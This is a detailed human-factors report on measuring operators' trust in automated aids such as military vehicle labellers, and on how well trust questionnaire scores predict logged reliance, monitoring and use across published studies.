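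Evaluators sometimes have good reason to change a questionnaire's wording. For example, an analyst asked about "the system" might think of the whole workstation, including a slow network, when the evaluator means only the vehicle labeller. But new wording can also change what people have in mind, so scores from the two versions may not be comparable.

Leaving out items can change the score even when nobody's opinion has changed. Suppose a unit has an average score of 5, and every analyst gives the lowest rating to the statements that the aid is underhanded and that it will cause harm. After reversal, those two items count as 7s. If the evaluator drops them because they sound absurd for a vehicle labeller, the unit's average falls to 4.6.

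Alpha is not much help in detecting such problems. Razin and Feigh report that it generally stays above 0.85 for this scale even when researchers use very different numbers of items. A better check is to randomly assign half the operators to the original version and half to the altered one, then compare their answers.

### Whether ratings can be averaged

Averaging assumes that the steps between ratings are equal, so that going from 2 to 3 is as big a change in trust as going from 5 to 6. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes these ratings as ordinal, which means that a 6 indicates more trust than a 5, but the size of the difference is unknown.

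Suppose five analysts rate an old aid and a new one on a single item. Suppose also that, on the uneven scale in the table, ratings of 2, 4, 5 and 6 stand for 20, 70, 80 and 90 units of trust.

| | Ratings | Average rating | Average on the uneven scale | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old aid | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 70 | 4 |
| New aid | 2, 2, 5, 6, 6 | 4.2 | 60 | 5 |

If the steps between ratings are equal, analysts trust the new aid slightly more on average. On the uneven scale they trust it less, even though the ratings are the same. The ratings alone cannot show which scale is right. The median is higher for the new aid on both scales because it depends only on the order of the ratings, but it doesn't show that two analysts gave the new aid a 2. For a small unit, the simplest solution is to report how many people gave each rating.

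Some comparisons of averages hold despite this problem. If every analyst had rated the new aid at least as high as the old one, and some higher, the new aid would have the higher average on any scale that kept the ratings in order. Very large differences, like those in the 2025 validation, are also unlikely to reverse. Small differences are more doubtful. So are claims such as "trust rose by 20%", because a scale that starts at 1 has no true zero.

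Evaluators can test whether the steps on a trust rating scale are equal by asking operators to compare changes directly. Suppose drone operators rate three successive versions of an automatic tracker 2, 4 and 6. If the steps are equal, trust rose as much from the first version to the second as from the second to the third. If most operators say the first improvement was much bigger, the steps are uneven. Averaging several items raises a similar problem, because rating a system "extremely" reliable may not represent the same amount of trust as rating it "not at all" deceptive.

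### What the scales have in common

Razin and Feigh identified 62 trust questionnaires in 173 experiments on automation, robots and other technology. Of these questionnaires, 24% came with no evidence of reliability or validity, and another 24% with only Cronbach's alpha. A third of the experiments used a questionnaire that the researchers had put together themselves, often with items borrowed from others.

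The questionnaires use very different terms, but Razin and Feigh argue that they mostly measure the same ten things. The table shows how many of 25 better-tested scales include each one.

| What the scale measures | Share of scales |
|---|---|
| Belief that the system can do the job | 76% |
| Belief that it will support the user's goals | 60% |
| Trust in general | 56% |
| Sense that the user and the system understand the task in the same way | 48% |
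| Intention to use it | 48% |
| Emotional response to it | 44% |
| Faith in technology | 40% |
| Belief that it will follow rules and norms | 36% |
| Familiarity | 24% |
| Resemblance to situations the user knows | 24% |

None of the ten appears in every scale, so two units' trust scores may not be comparable if they used different questionnaires. Nearly half the scales also include items on the intention to use the system. If an evaluator counts those items as part of the trust score, the score can be expected to predict intentions because it partly measures them.

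Razin and Feigh then combined results from 15 studies to see how these beliefs relate to each other. General trust had a correlation of 0.47 with belief in the system's ability, 0.40 with belief that it follows rules, and 0.37 with belief that it supports the user's goals. These are partial correlations, so they account for the other factors in each study. People's trust therefore seems to depend on more than performance. If a scale covers only understanding and performance, an operator who thinks a targeting aid is accurate but doubts that it follows the rules of engagement would have little chance to express that doubt.

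General trust had a partial correlation of 0.63 with the intention to use the system, after an adjustment for possible unpublished results. Trust therefore accounted for about 40% (0.63 squared) of the variation in intentions that the other factors left unexplained. Results varied widely across the seven studies behind this figure, and people who intend to use a system may not do so. Of the 29 relationships that Razin and Feigh examined, 15 rest on a single study.

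### Answering under rank and unit pressure

Most participants in these validation studies were students or online volunteers, who had nothing to lose by giving a system a low score. A soldier, however, may be rating an aid that the commander asked for, on a form that a superior officer collects. An analyst who distrusts the aid may still give it a 6 to avoid seeming difficult or behind the times. Pressure can also lower scores, for example if a crew fears that the aid will replace them and agrees to mark it down.

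Checking internal consistency would not reveal either problem. If some analysts rate every item favourably to please the commander and others answer honestly, the items correlate more strongly and alpha may rise. Nearly identical answers across a unit are a better warning sign, though they could also mean that everyone had the same experience with the aid.

Leaving names off the form helps operators answer candidly, but not if a crew has four members and the form asks for rank and years of service, since those details can identify them. It is better for someone outside the chain of command to collect the answers and give commanders results only for large groups. To estimate how much pressure affects the answers, evaluators can randomly give some operators an anonymous form and others a named one. If the anonymous group's trust scores average 4.6 and the named group's average 5.4, this suggests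 that people raise their scores when others can identify them. Operators who doubt that the form is anonymous will still hold back, so the true effect may be larger.

Evaluators can use randomised response for particularly sensitive questions. Each analyst secretly tosses a coin before answering whether they have serious doubts about the aid. Those who get heads say yes whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully, so a yes doesn't show whether a particular analyst has doubts.

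Suppose 26 of 40 analysts say yes. About 20 would have got heads and said yes regardless, which leaves 6 yeses among the 20 who answered truthfully, so about 30% of the unit has serious doubts. With 40 people, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way, compared with 14 if everyone had answered a direct question honestly. The method could work across a brigade but would be almost useless for a single crew.

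### What operators can report that logs miss

A log can show that an analyst never opens the raw image, but not why. The analyst may trust the labels, the image may take a minute to load, or a supervisor may have told the team to work faster. Each reason calls for a different response, and the analyst can often give the reason in one sentence. Standard trust scales don't include a question about why analysts skip the image, so evaluators need to add an open-ended one. They should treat the answers with some caution, because people don't always know why they do things.

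Questionnaires can also cover situations that operators have not yet met. An evaluator can ask analysts how far they would trust the vehicle labeller in snow, or against an enemy that uses decoys, months before any log could contain such cases. Law and Scheutz (2019), in *Trust*, describe two experiments in which people watched a robot do some tasks and then rated their trust in it for others. Trust carried over most readily to similar tasks and to simple ones. If analysts expect the aid to do as well in snow as in the desert, and its developers know that it won't, the unit can correct that expectation before it deploys.

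Finally, a questionnaire can record reluctance that operators are not allowed to act on. If a unit requires analysts to use the aid's label for every vehicle, the log will show full use whatever they think of it. An evaluator can ask how often they would use the aid if they had the choice. Analysts in such a unit may also hesitate to criticise the aid, so protecting their anonymity matters most there.

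## How closely questionnaire scores match logged behaviour

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that measured both and found that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a trust questionnaire can replace interaction logs. A review chapter in Patton's dissertation covers the same question and lists the individual correlations that make up the average.

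### Comparing one person with another

Patton searched human-factors journals and conference papers for studies that asked people how much they trusted an automated system and recorded whether they used it or agreed with it. The average correlation between trust and reliance was 0.15, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. Trust therefore accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance. If both follow a bell curve, an analyst with above-average trust has about a 55% chance of above-average reliance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

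The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The table groups them by the behaviour that Patton says each study measured and gives simple averages calculated from her list.

| Behaviour | Papers | Correlations | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with alerts or advice | 4 | 10 | −0.22 to 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Reliance on the all-clear | 5 | 9 | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Switching the automation on | 3 | 6 | −0.23 to 0.71 | 0.07 |

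All nine correlations for reliance on the all-clear are positive, which may mean that trust shows more when people refrain from acting than when they act. But studies grouped under the same label defined their measures differently, and several correlations come from the same people. Huegli and colleagues, for example, report four correlations from what appears to be one group of 98 people. In that group, trust correlated at −0.22 and −0.03 with compliance, and at 0.20 and 0.13 with reliance on the all-clear. The average of the four, 0.02, describes neither behaviour well.

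The extreme values mostly come from small samples. The correlation of 0.71 comes from an experiment by Muir and Moray with six participants, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.97. Another correlation from the same paper, also based on six people, is −0.16. The lowest value, −0.23, comes from 18 people.

In a study of 360 participants by Chien and colleagues, trust correlated with compliance at 0.30 for an aid that did less of the work and at 0.09 for one that did more. The sample is large enough to make both figures fairly precise, so the strength of the link seems to vary from one aid to another. A correlation from a trial of one system would therefore be a poor guide to the next.

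Patton describes her average as weighted, and she also gives a figure of 0.13 in her discussion. The plain average of the 25 correlations is 0.145, and weighting each by its number of participants gives 0.165. These differences are small, but removing the paper by Chien and colleagues lowers the weighted average to 0.10. That paper accounts for just over half of the listed participants, partly because three groups of 120 appear alongside the full 360 and are probably the same people. The listed sample sizes add up to 2,132, but the number of different people is probably closer to 900.

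Unreported results may also have pushed the average up. Wiczorek and Meyer published a significant correlation of 0.31 between trust and reliance. They gave no figure for the correlation between trust and compliance, which was not significant, so the average could include only the higher figure. Patton had to leave out many other papers because they did not report the statistics she needed.

The list still fits a weak positive link better than no link, since 17 of the 25 correlations are positive and the largest sample has one of 0.30. Patton also found a more useful predictor in her own experiments: people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in doing the task themselves. To use this predictor, an evaluator has to ask about self-confidence as well as trust.

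### Trust and gaze

Patton separately averaged the correlations between trust and monitoring of the automation, and got −0.31. People who reported more trust tended to monitor less, and trust accounted for almost 10% of the variation in monitoring. She suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust, because it is unobtrusive and can track changes in trust from moment to moment.

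There is less evidence for this than there is on reliance. The −0.31 is an average of three correlations, from 41 people in total. Two of the correlations come from the same 35 people in a study of automated driving by Hergeth and colleagues, and the third comes from six people in Muir and Moray's work.

Patton left out a fourth correlation, from a study by Pak and colleagues in which 45 people could click for more information before accepting or rejecting the aid's suggestion. The correlation between trust and clicking was +0.35, so people who trusted the aid more also clicked for more information more often. Patton excluded it because a click takes more effort than a glance, and the new information takes effort to understand. That is a fair reason to keep the two apart. But clicking for more information is a verification action that a military log can record, whereas most workstations have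 no eye tracker. Evaluators are therefore most likely to have records of clicks, and the only correlation in the list for that behaviour has the opposite sign from the headline figure. Including it shrinks the average to −0.14.

A later analysis supports a link between trust and gaze, but only for one kind of trust. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023, hosted by NASA) combined three experiments in which people had an automated system for one of their tasks. It distinguished trust based on how well the automation performs, how it works (process) and what it is for (purpose). People with more performance-based trust looked at the automated task less often, while the other two kinds of trust showed no such link.

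An evaluator who averages all the items on a long questionnaire could therefore dilute any relation between the scores and gaze. However, the researchers ran the analysis to quantify a link they had already seen signs of in their own earlier data, so it gives weaker support than a new experiment would. They also measured gaze at the automated task, and trust may relate differently to time spent looking at the raw data.

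Workload can also affect how long people look at an automated task, so less looking doesn't necessarily mean more trust. Patton describes a study in which Zhang and Yang raised people's workload. The participants looked at the automated task for less time, but their trust stayed the same. When Karpinsky and colleagues raised the workload in another study, people looked less and also trusted the automation less.

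### Military operators

Ranes and colleagues compared trust scores with logs for 17 US Army aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours. Each aviator did four trials of about five minutes on a simulator that combined four tasks: monitoring the aircraft's systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. Automation was available for all four tasks. It was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two, in random order.

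The researchers use three behavioural terms in their own way, and the results make little sense without them.

- Reliance is the time an aviator had the automation switched on.
- Delegation is switching it on without being asked, which is the usual meaning.
- Compliance is switching it on after a prompt. The prompt appeared when the aviator's performance on a task fell below a set level.

This prompt was an offer to take over a task, not an alert, so an aviator who ignored it had turned down help but had not necessarily disbelieved anything the system reported.

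Before the trials, the aviators filled in a six-item questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation, or trait trust. After each trial, they completed the 12-item checklist to measure state trust, meaning their trust in the system they had just used. The table gives a p-value for each link between a trust score and a logged behaviour. This is the probability of seeing a link at least that strong by chance if none existed.

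| Logged behaviour | Trait trust | State trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Above 0.48 | Above 0.48 |
| Delegation | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Compliance | 0.72 | 0.39 |

None of these is close to the usual threshold of 0.05. Trait trust did predict state trust, though only just (p = 0.047), so trust scores were linked only to another questionnaire.

The type of task and the aviators' workload predicted behaviour better than trust scores did. Aviators delegated resource management at least once in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to comply with a prompt when they rated their workload as higher, with an average rating of 20.8 when they complied and 15.9 when they didn't. Workload and trust can be hard to separate, though. Patton describes a study by Chien and colleagues in which people under a heavier load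 complied more and also reported more trust.

Ranes and colleagues conclude that there was no relationship between the trust aviators reported and how they used the automation, but a sample of 17 is too small to establish that. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.15, as in Patton's review, a study of this size would detect it only about 9% of the time. A study would need roughly 350 aviators to have an 80% chance of detecting it. These figures are approximate because the researchers used a more elaborate model that draws on all four trials. However, that model can't help much with trait trust, because each aviator has only one trait trust score.

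The study's result is therefore as consistent with Patton's average as it is with no link at all. But the link is unlikely to be strong enough for an evaluator to use the checklist in place of the log.

The aviators rated their state trust after each five-minute trial, so a score reflects both what happened in the trial and any attitude that influenced it. They also used the 70% reliable automation about as much as the 90% reliable automation. Perhaps five minutes was too short to notice the difference. If so, it was also too short for trust and use to adjust to the system, and the results might be quite different for a crew that has worked with an aid for six months.

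Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied a task closer to weapons use, combat identification, which means telling friend from foe. Their simulated rifle-mounted aid sent out a signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replied. The researchers tested whether telling people the aid's reliability changed how they relied on it. They also tried measuring reliance through response bias, a person's general readiness to give one answer over the other. This measure suits the task because someone who relies on the aid should become more willing to treat a figure as hostile when no reply comes back.

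Patton lists three correlations between trust and reliance from this work, dated 2011. They are 0.11, 0.15 and 0.21, from groups of 25 or 26 people. All three are close to her overall average and well below the roughly 0.39 needed for statistical significance in a group of that size. They are compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.5. They provide no evidence that the risk of friendly fire makes trust and reliance correlate more strongly, but they don't rule it out.

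### Signallers at work

The studies discussed so far took place in simulators or laboratories. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed signallers at four British railway signalling centres using an automated system they had worked with for at least five years. The system sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which goes first when trains run late. Signallers seldom turn it off completely. They usually let it run and, when they disagree with it, set a route themselves or block the automation from a section of track.

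An observer sat with each signaller for 90 minutes in the late afternoon and noted every five seconds what he was doing. The signallers spent 48% of their time on average watching the screens, 9% intervening and 22% on "quiet time", such as chatting or making tea. The rest went on planning, communications and, at one centre, cameras at level crossings. Afterwards, each signaller rated 19 statements about the Automated Route Setting (ARS) system, including "I trust ARS".

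The researchers analysed 19 of the 21 signallers. Workstations handle different amounts of traffic, so the researchers sorted signallers into high, medium and low groups for each activity by comparing each person with others at the same workstation. They then compared the high and low groups.

| Activity | Low and high groups | Statements with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Intervening | 8 and 5 people | 7 of 19, including "I trust ARS" |
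| Quiet time | 7 and 7 people | 2 of 19 |
| Watching the screens | 8 and 6 people | None |

The signallers who intervened less reported more trust. They were also more likely to agree that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. This is the clearest sign in the studies of professionals that trust scores and behaviour can correspond, and it comes from experienced signallers doing their real jobs.

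The size of the effect is harder to judge. The gap in trust between the two groups was about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large, but comparing only the extremes makes a link look stronger than it would across everyone. The researchers also ran 57 comparisons of single statements. By chance alone, about three would have been significant at the 0.05 level, or one for each activity. Intervention had seven significant results, well above the one expected by chance. Quiet time had only two, so the finding that more trusting signallers took more time away from the task is much less secure.

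The lack of any difference in screen-watching is similarly weak evidence. With 8 people in one group and 6 in the other, the gap had to reach about 1.2 standard deviations to be significant. The observer also judged from posture whether a signaller was watching. When a signaller sat back with his hands behind his head, nobody could tell whether he was paying attention. Eye tracking might have revealed a link that this method missed.

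An observer recorded the behaviour in the study, and a log would not have captured it in quite the same form. A signalling log could count interventions and probably time them, but it would not show that a signaller was reading a newspaper. The researchers also happened to observe three signallers twice, and the results raise doubts about how well 90 minutes represents anyone's habits. One signaller behaved almost identically both times. Another differed, but there was disruption on one of the days. The third intervened much more on one day than on the other at the same workstation, although it reportedly ran smoothly on both, so the researchers might have grouped him differently depending on the day.

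### When the aid gets better or worse

A correlation across operators shows whether those who trust the aid more also rely on it more. An evaluator may also want to know whether reliance changes along with trust when the aid changes. The two answers can differ, as in this invented example of four analysts before and after a software update, where reliance is how often they follow the aid when they disagree with it.

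| Analyst | Trust before | Reliance before | Trust after | Reliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 60% | 4 | 70% |
| B | 4 | 40% | 5 | 50% |
| C | 5 | 40% | 6 | 50% |
| D | 6 | 60% | 7 | 70% |

All four analysts trust the aid more after the update and follow it more often. But the correlation between trust and reliance across the analysts is exactly zero both before and after the update.

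Patton and Wickens examined experiments that varied the reliability of the automation. Trust and reliance rose with reliability, but trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance. The dissertation also reports that trust and reliance consistently moved in the same direction in such experiments. In one, by Bowden and colleagues, the two moved together when only people's perception of the reliability had changed.

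This result supports the use of questionnaires more than the correlation of 0.15 does, because a rise in a group's average trust after an upgrade would usually come with a rise in reliance. But an evaluator who assumed that the two rose equally would overestimate the change in behaviour. Nor should evaluators treat "twice as fast" as a conversion rate, because a seven-point rating and a percentage of decisions have no natural common unit, and the ratio depends on how the researcher puts them on one scale.

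Two of the six studies reviewed in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) fit the same pattern. Both were experiments with AI advice. In one, the AI made errors, and people's trust ratings fell further than their reliance did. In the other, higher risk affected the trust people reported more than it affected their behaviour. The remaining four studies did not measure behaviour in a way that allowed this comparison.

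The opposite can happen too. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, recruited people online to judge whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, in a ratio of 51 to 49. Participants gave a first answer, saw the aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Over six blocks of 50 images, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 points for half the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half. All participants rated their trust on a sliding scale every ten images.

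Trust showed no detectable change in either group. Reliance, measured as the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer, rose by about 2 percentage points per block in the group whose aid improved and fell by about 3 in the group whose aid got worse. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was. An evaluator who had only the trust ratings would have missed the aid's decline from perfect accuracy to chance.

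However, reliance could have risen and fallen with the aid's reliability even if people did not notice the change. An aid that is always right disagrees with people only when they are wrong, and they are probably less sure of those answers. An aid that is right half the time often disagrees with people who are right. Suppose someone's first answer is correct 70% of the time, and they switch to the aid's answer in 50% of disagreements when they are wrong and 35% when they are right. They would switch in 50% of disagreements with the perfect aid and about 40% with the 50% reliable aid, without changing how they decide. That difference is about the size of the shift that Holland and colleagues observed.

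The researchers also excluded 59 of the 139 people they recruited, because these participants' first answers were so inaccurate that they did not seem engaged in the task. An earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, with a similar design, had a different result for trust, which fell whether the aid was improving or getting worse. People's accuracy still followed the aid's reliability. In both experiments, trust ratings failed to track that reliability.

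### Risk and sudden failures

Trust and behaviour moved together in a driving simulator. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had 40 people use a simulated automated car that let them watch videos but required them to take over when necessary. The first drive was in sunshine, and the car drove well. The second was in heavy rain with poor visibility. The car occasionally swerved slightly, and participants were warned that half their pay depended on how well they drove. The researchers asked for a trust rating from 1 to 7 eight times in each drive, recorded every time a driver switched the automation off and tracked where drivers looked.

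| Average per drive | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Share of gaze on the video | 42% | 27% |

All three measures shifted towards caution by a large amount. But these are group averages, so they do not show that the drivers whose trust fell most were the ones who took over most often. The researchers also note that, among earlier driving studies, three found a correlation between trust and monitoring and two did not.

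The high-risk drive combined several changes, which makes the result harder to apply elsewhere. Some drivers may have taken over because the car had just swerved, whatever they thought of it in general. Everyone also did the low-risk drive first, but the researchers argue that this order probably did not create the difference, because growing familiarity should have raised trust in the second drive.

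In a third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Half the drivers experienced these failures early on, and the researchers tracked this group's trust ratings and gaze over time. Trust fell immediately and recovered over several ratings. Drivers looked at the road more as soon as the car failed, but soon went back to their videos. For a while, they still reported reduced trust even though they were watching the road about as little as before.

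Whether a questionnaire matches the log can therefore depend on when it is given. An evaluator who surveyed these drivers just after the failure would have found low trust and close monitoring. A little later, trust ratings would still have been low, but the gaze record would have looked normal. The researchers cannot tell whether attention recovers faster than trust or whether their measure of gaze was too coarse to show a slower return. This part of the analysis also included only about 20 drivers.

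### What the pattern supports

The evidence is strongest against using a trust score to single out individuals. Suppose a unit has 40 analysts, and an evaluator wants to check the work of the ten who rely on the aid most, so picks the ten with the highest trust scores. If the correlation between trust score and reliance is 0.15, about three of those picked will be among the ten most reliant, compared with two or three if the evaluator had picked at random.

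Changes in a group's average trust are more informative. Trust and reliance usually moved in the same direction when researchers changed the aid's reliability or the risk, so a sharp fall in a unit's scores is a good reason to check its logs. The fall does not show how much reliance has changed, and steady scores do not guarantee that the aid or the unit's use of it has stayed the same.

The main evidence that trust scores are linked to behaviour in professional work comes from 13 signallers in the two groups that Balfe and colleagues compared for intervention, and the main evidence against a link comes from 17 aviators in a simulator. None of these studies paired trust scores with logs from a military unit on operations, so an evaluator in such a unit has little basis for assuming any particular correlation and would have to measure it there.

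## Why trust scores and behaviour diverge

The average correlation between trust and reliance is only 0.15. Operators' behaviour may depend largely on something other than trust, in which case evaluators need to ask them about more than trust. It is also possible that trust matters a good deal but researchers measure it, or the behaviour, too poorly to find the link. Evaluators would then need better questions or more decisions from each operator.

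### Confidence in one's own skill

An operator deciding whether to use an aid compares it with the alternative, usually doing the job by hand. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, modelled this choice using operators' trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the system manually. In its simplest form, the model predicts that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. Two analysts might both rate their trust in the vehicle labeller at 5 out of 10, so a trust questionnaire alone could not distinguish them. But if one rates her own skill at 8 and the other rates his at 3, the model predicts that she will work from the imagery and he will use the labels.

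Patton tested this idea in three experiments. In the first, 150 students ran a simulated warehouse, where they dispatched trucks as they filled while matching package codes. An optional aid told them when a truck was full. After practising with and without it, they chose twice whether to have it on. Students who never chose the aid trusted it less than the rest, but those who chose it once and those who chose it twice reported similar trust. Self-confidence differed between all three groups and was lowest among those who chose the aid twice.

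In the second experiment, 50 people recruited online tried to find a hostile ship among 5 to 20 ships. Use of an optional aid correlated with trust at 0.25 and with trust minus self-confidence at 0.27. Neither correlation was statistically significant, and the second was barely larger than the first, so this experiment gives the model little support. People's performance without the aid was unrelated to how often they used it (a correlation of 0.007), although the aid raised average accuracy from 26% to 43%.

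The third experiment used the same task with 86 people and 2, 15 or 28 ships.

| Ships | Average trust | Average self-confidence | Trials with the aid on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 45% |
| 15 | 3.2 to 3.3 | 2.3 to 2.4 | 78% |
| 28 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 83% |

As the number of ships increased from 2 to 15, trust hardly changed but use rose by 33 percentage points. Operators' self-confidence fell, so an evaluator who had asked about it would have had some warning of the rise in use.

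Across individuals, use correlated with trust at 0.12, with self-confidence at −0.28 and with trust minus self-confidence at 0.32. The difference accounts for about 10% of the variation in use and self-confidence alone for about 8%, so the trust question adds little. When Patton included the number of ships and the ratings in a statistical model, self-confidence still predicted use but trust did not. With 28 ships, however, trust was the better predictor, correlating with use at 0.31 compared with −0.09 for self-confidence.

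The difference between a trust rating and a self-confidence rating contains the random error in both. Patton tried to avoid this by asking people directly whether they or the aid were better at the task, but the combined answers correlated with use of the aid at only 0.24. Evaluators can report trust and self-confidence separately.

Participants in all three experiments gave these ratings after choosing whether to use the aid, so someone who had left it off may have reported high self-confidence to justify the choice. In the warehouse experiment, students who did the truck task by hand before trying the aid were more likely to choose it later than students who started with the aid, yet the average gap between self-confidence and trust was almost the same in both groups. Patton suggests that the aid's benefit may be more obvious to people who have already struggled without it.

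Patton also cites an experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer in which trust affected reliance but self-confidence did not. Their aid was always on, and she suggests that agreeing with a running aid may be a different decision from switching one on. A vehicle labeller that marks every detection is closer to theirs, so the self-confidence result may apply better to a drone's optional tracker.

### Workload, deadlines and orders

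An operator who is ordered to use an aid, or has no time to work without it, will use it whether or not they trust it. If such constraints explain the weak correlation, trust should predict behaviour only where operators are free to choose. Patton describes a similar proposal by Hoff and Bashir, who expect a weaker link when operators have little freedom to decide or cannot tell how much the automation is helping.

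Constraints such as time pressure weaken the correlation between trust scores and acceptance rates most when they differ between operators. Suppose that, with time to think, analyst A trusts the aid and accepts 90% of its labels, while analyst B distrusts it and accepts 50%. A works a quiet shift, where time pressure forces acceptance of 20% of the labels, and B works a busy one, where it forces acceptance of 90%. Overall, A accepts 92% of the labels and B accepts 95%, even though B trusts the aid less.

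A: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 92%

B: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%

Operator B distrusts the aid but accepts more of its labels than operator A. An evaluator who compared only the decisions they made without time pressure would find that B accepts fewer, as B's distrust would suggest.

The experimental evidence on workload is less consistent. In Patton's warehouse task, harder package codes cut matching accuracy from 93% to 81% but did not detectably change how many students chose the truck aid. Use did rise with difficulty in the ship task, where the aid helped with the task that had become harder. Workload can also affect two forms of reliance differently. A single trust score could not have predicted both changes in the study by Chien and colleagues, where a heavier load came with more trust and compliance but, Patton reports, reliance on the all-clear was highest under a light load.

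Parasuraman and Riley warned in 1997 that the use of automation is hard to predict because trust, workload and risk interact and because individuals differ widely. None of the experiments described here compared operators ordered to use an aid with operators free to refuse it, so the idea that orders help explain the divergence is an inference. A force could test it in training by requiring randomly chosen crews to use the aid and leaving it optional for the rest.

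### General questions and single acts

The social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein offered a general explanation for weak links between attitudes and behaviour. Their compatibility principle holds that an attitude predicts behaviour best when both concern the same action, object, setting and time. A person's attitude to exercise is a poor guide to whether they will go running this Tuesday, but a better guide to how active they are over a year. Similarly, an analyst's opinion of the vehicle labeller should predict their overall pattern of decisions across hundreds of labels better than their decision on detection 412.

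Trust scales can also measure whether operators believe a system is trustworthy rather than whether they are willing to rely on it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* takes this distinction from a model by Mayer and colleagues, which defines trust as the willingness to act on such a belief. The belief concerns ability, integrity and good intentions, which several items on the 12-item checklist cover. An analyst could therefore rate the labeller highly for being well made and honest, yet be unwilling to accept its label on a truck in haze.

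If the compatibility principle explains the weak correlation, more specific questions should predict behaviour better. The findings are mixed. Sato and colleagues linked gaze to trust in the automation's performance but not to trust in its process or purpose, which is consistent with the principle. But in Patton's third experiment, people's agreement that the automation was better than them "at this task" correlated with use at 0.17, hardly more than the 0.12 for trust.

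That question still concerned ability, not whether operators would switch the aid on. A fully matched question, such as "Will you switch the aid on when there are 15 ships?", would probably predict use better, but operators would be forecasting their own behaviour. An evaluator who needs that forecast may find it useful, but even an accurate forecast would not show that trust had guided the choice.

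### Random error in both measures

Random error weakens correlations even when the questions are well chosen. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people. The attenuation formula shows how it limits a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trust score × reliability of behavioural measure)

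If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.9 for the trust scale and 0.4 for the behavioural measure, the evaluator will observe a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.30 on average.

A reliability of 0.4 is plausible even for an objective log, because a log can record exactly what an analyst did and still be a poor measure of how that analyst differs from the others. Suppose analysts' long-run acceptance rates average 94%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Their observed rates will vary more than this, because the share an analyst accepts in any particular batch also varies by chance.

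| Decisions per analyst | Standard deviation due to chance | Reliability | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.3 points | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 2.4 points | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 points | 0.88 | 0.44 |

The last column is again calculated with an assumed reliability of 0.9 for the trust scale. With only 20 decisions per operator, a fairly strong correlation between trust and behaviour shrinks almost to Patton's average.

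Dang, King and Inzlicht argued in 2020 that the behavioural tasks psychologists use often separate individuals poorly, which helps explain why scores on those tasks correlate weakly with questionnaires. A task that affects everyone in much the same way is useful for comparing two conditions, because individual differences add little noise, but it is poor at distinguishing between individuals.

Random measurement error probably explains part of the weak correlation between trust and reliance. If the trust and reliance measures in the studies Patton reviewed typically had reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the average correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.25, which is still weak. The trust questionnaire in her third experiment had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87, so error in the questionnaire should have lowered the correlation by only about 7%. The measure of people's choices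 was probably noisier, since each block had only five trials. But the same choices correlated with self-confidence at −0.28, so noise in the choices cannot explain why their correlation with trust was weaker.

Evaluators can check a log's reliability by calculating each analyst's acceptance rate separately for odd and even days. If the two rates rank the analysts in much the same order, random error is not the main problem. This check can overstate reliability if one analyst always works nights and sees the haziest images, because that analyst's rate will be consistent for reasons unrelated to attitude.

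### Crews who resemble one another

Military operators go through the same selection and training, so they may differ less in trust than the general public does. A narrower range of trust scores weakens the correlation between trust and reliance. If the correlation is 0.5 in the general public, and selection halves the spread of trust scores, it falls to about 0.28 among those selected. This assumes that the relationship is linear and that other influences on reliance vary as much among those selected as in the general public.

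The findings do not fit this account neatly. If it were correct, studies of students should find much stronger links between trust and behaviour than studies of professionals. But Patton's participants were students and online volunteers who had not been selected for a job, and her correlations between trust and use were only 0.12 and 0.25. Among professionals, trust was linked to intervention in the study of railway signallers but had no detectable link to behaviour in the study of army aviators.

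The third experiment also counts against this explanation. With 28 ships, most people used the aid nearly all the time, so there was little variation in behaviour for trust to predict. Patton therefore advises caution about the correlations in that condition, yet the correlation for trust was 0.31, higher than with 2 or 15 ships. Similarity between crew members in a military unit could still make a weak correlation weaker.

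### Within one operator and across operators

In the invented example of the software update, trust and reliance rose together in each of the four analysts but were uncorrelated across analysts. An evaluator who pooled all eight pairs of scores would get a correlation of 0.18, which describes neither relationship.

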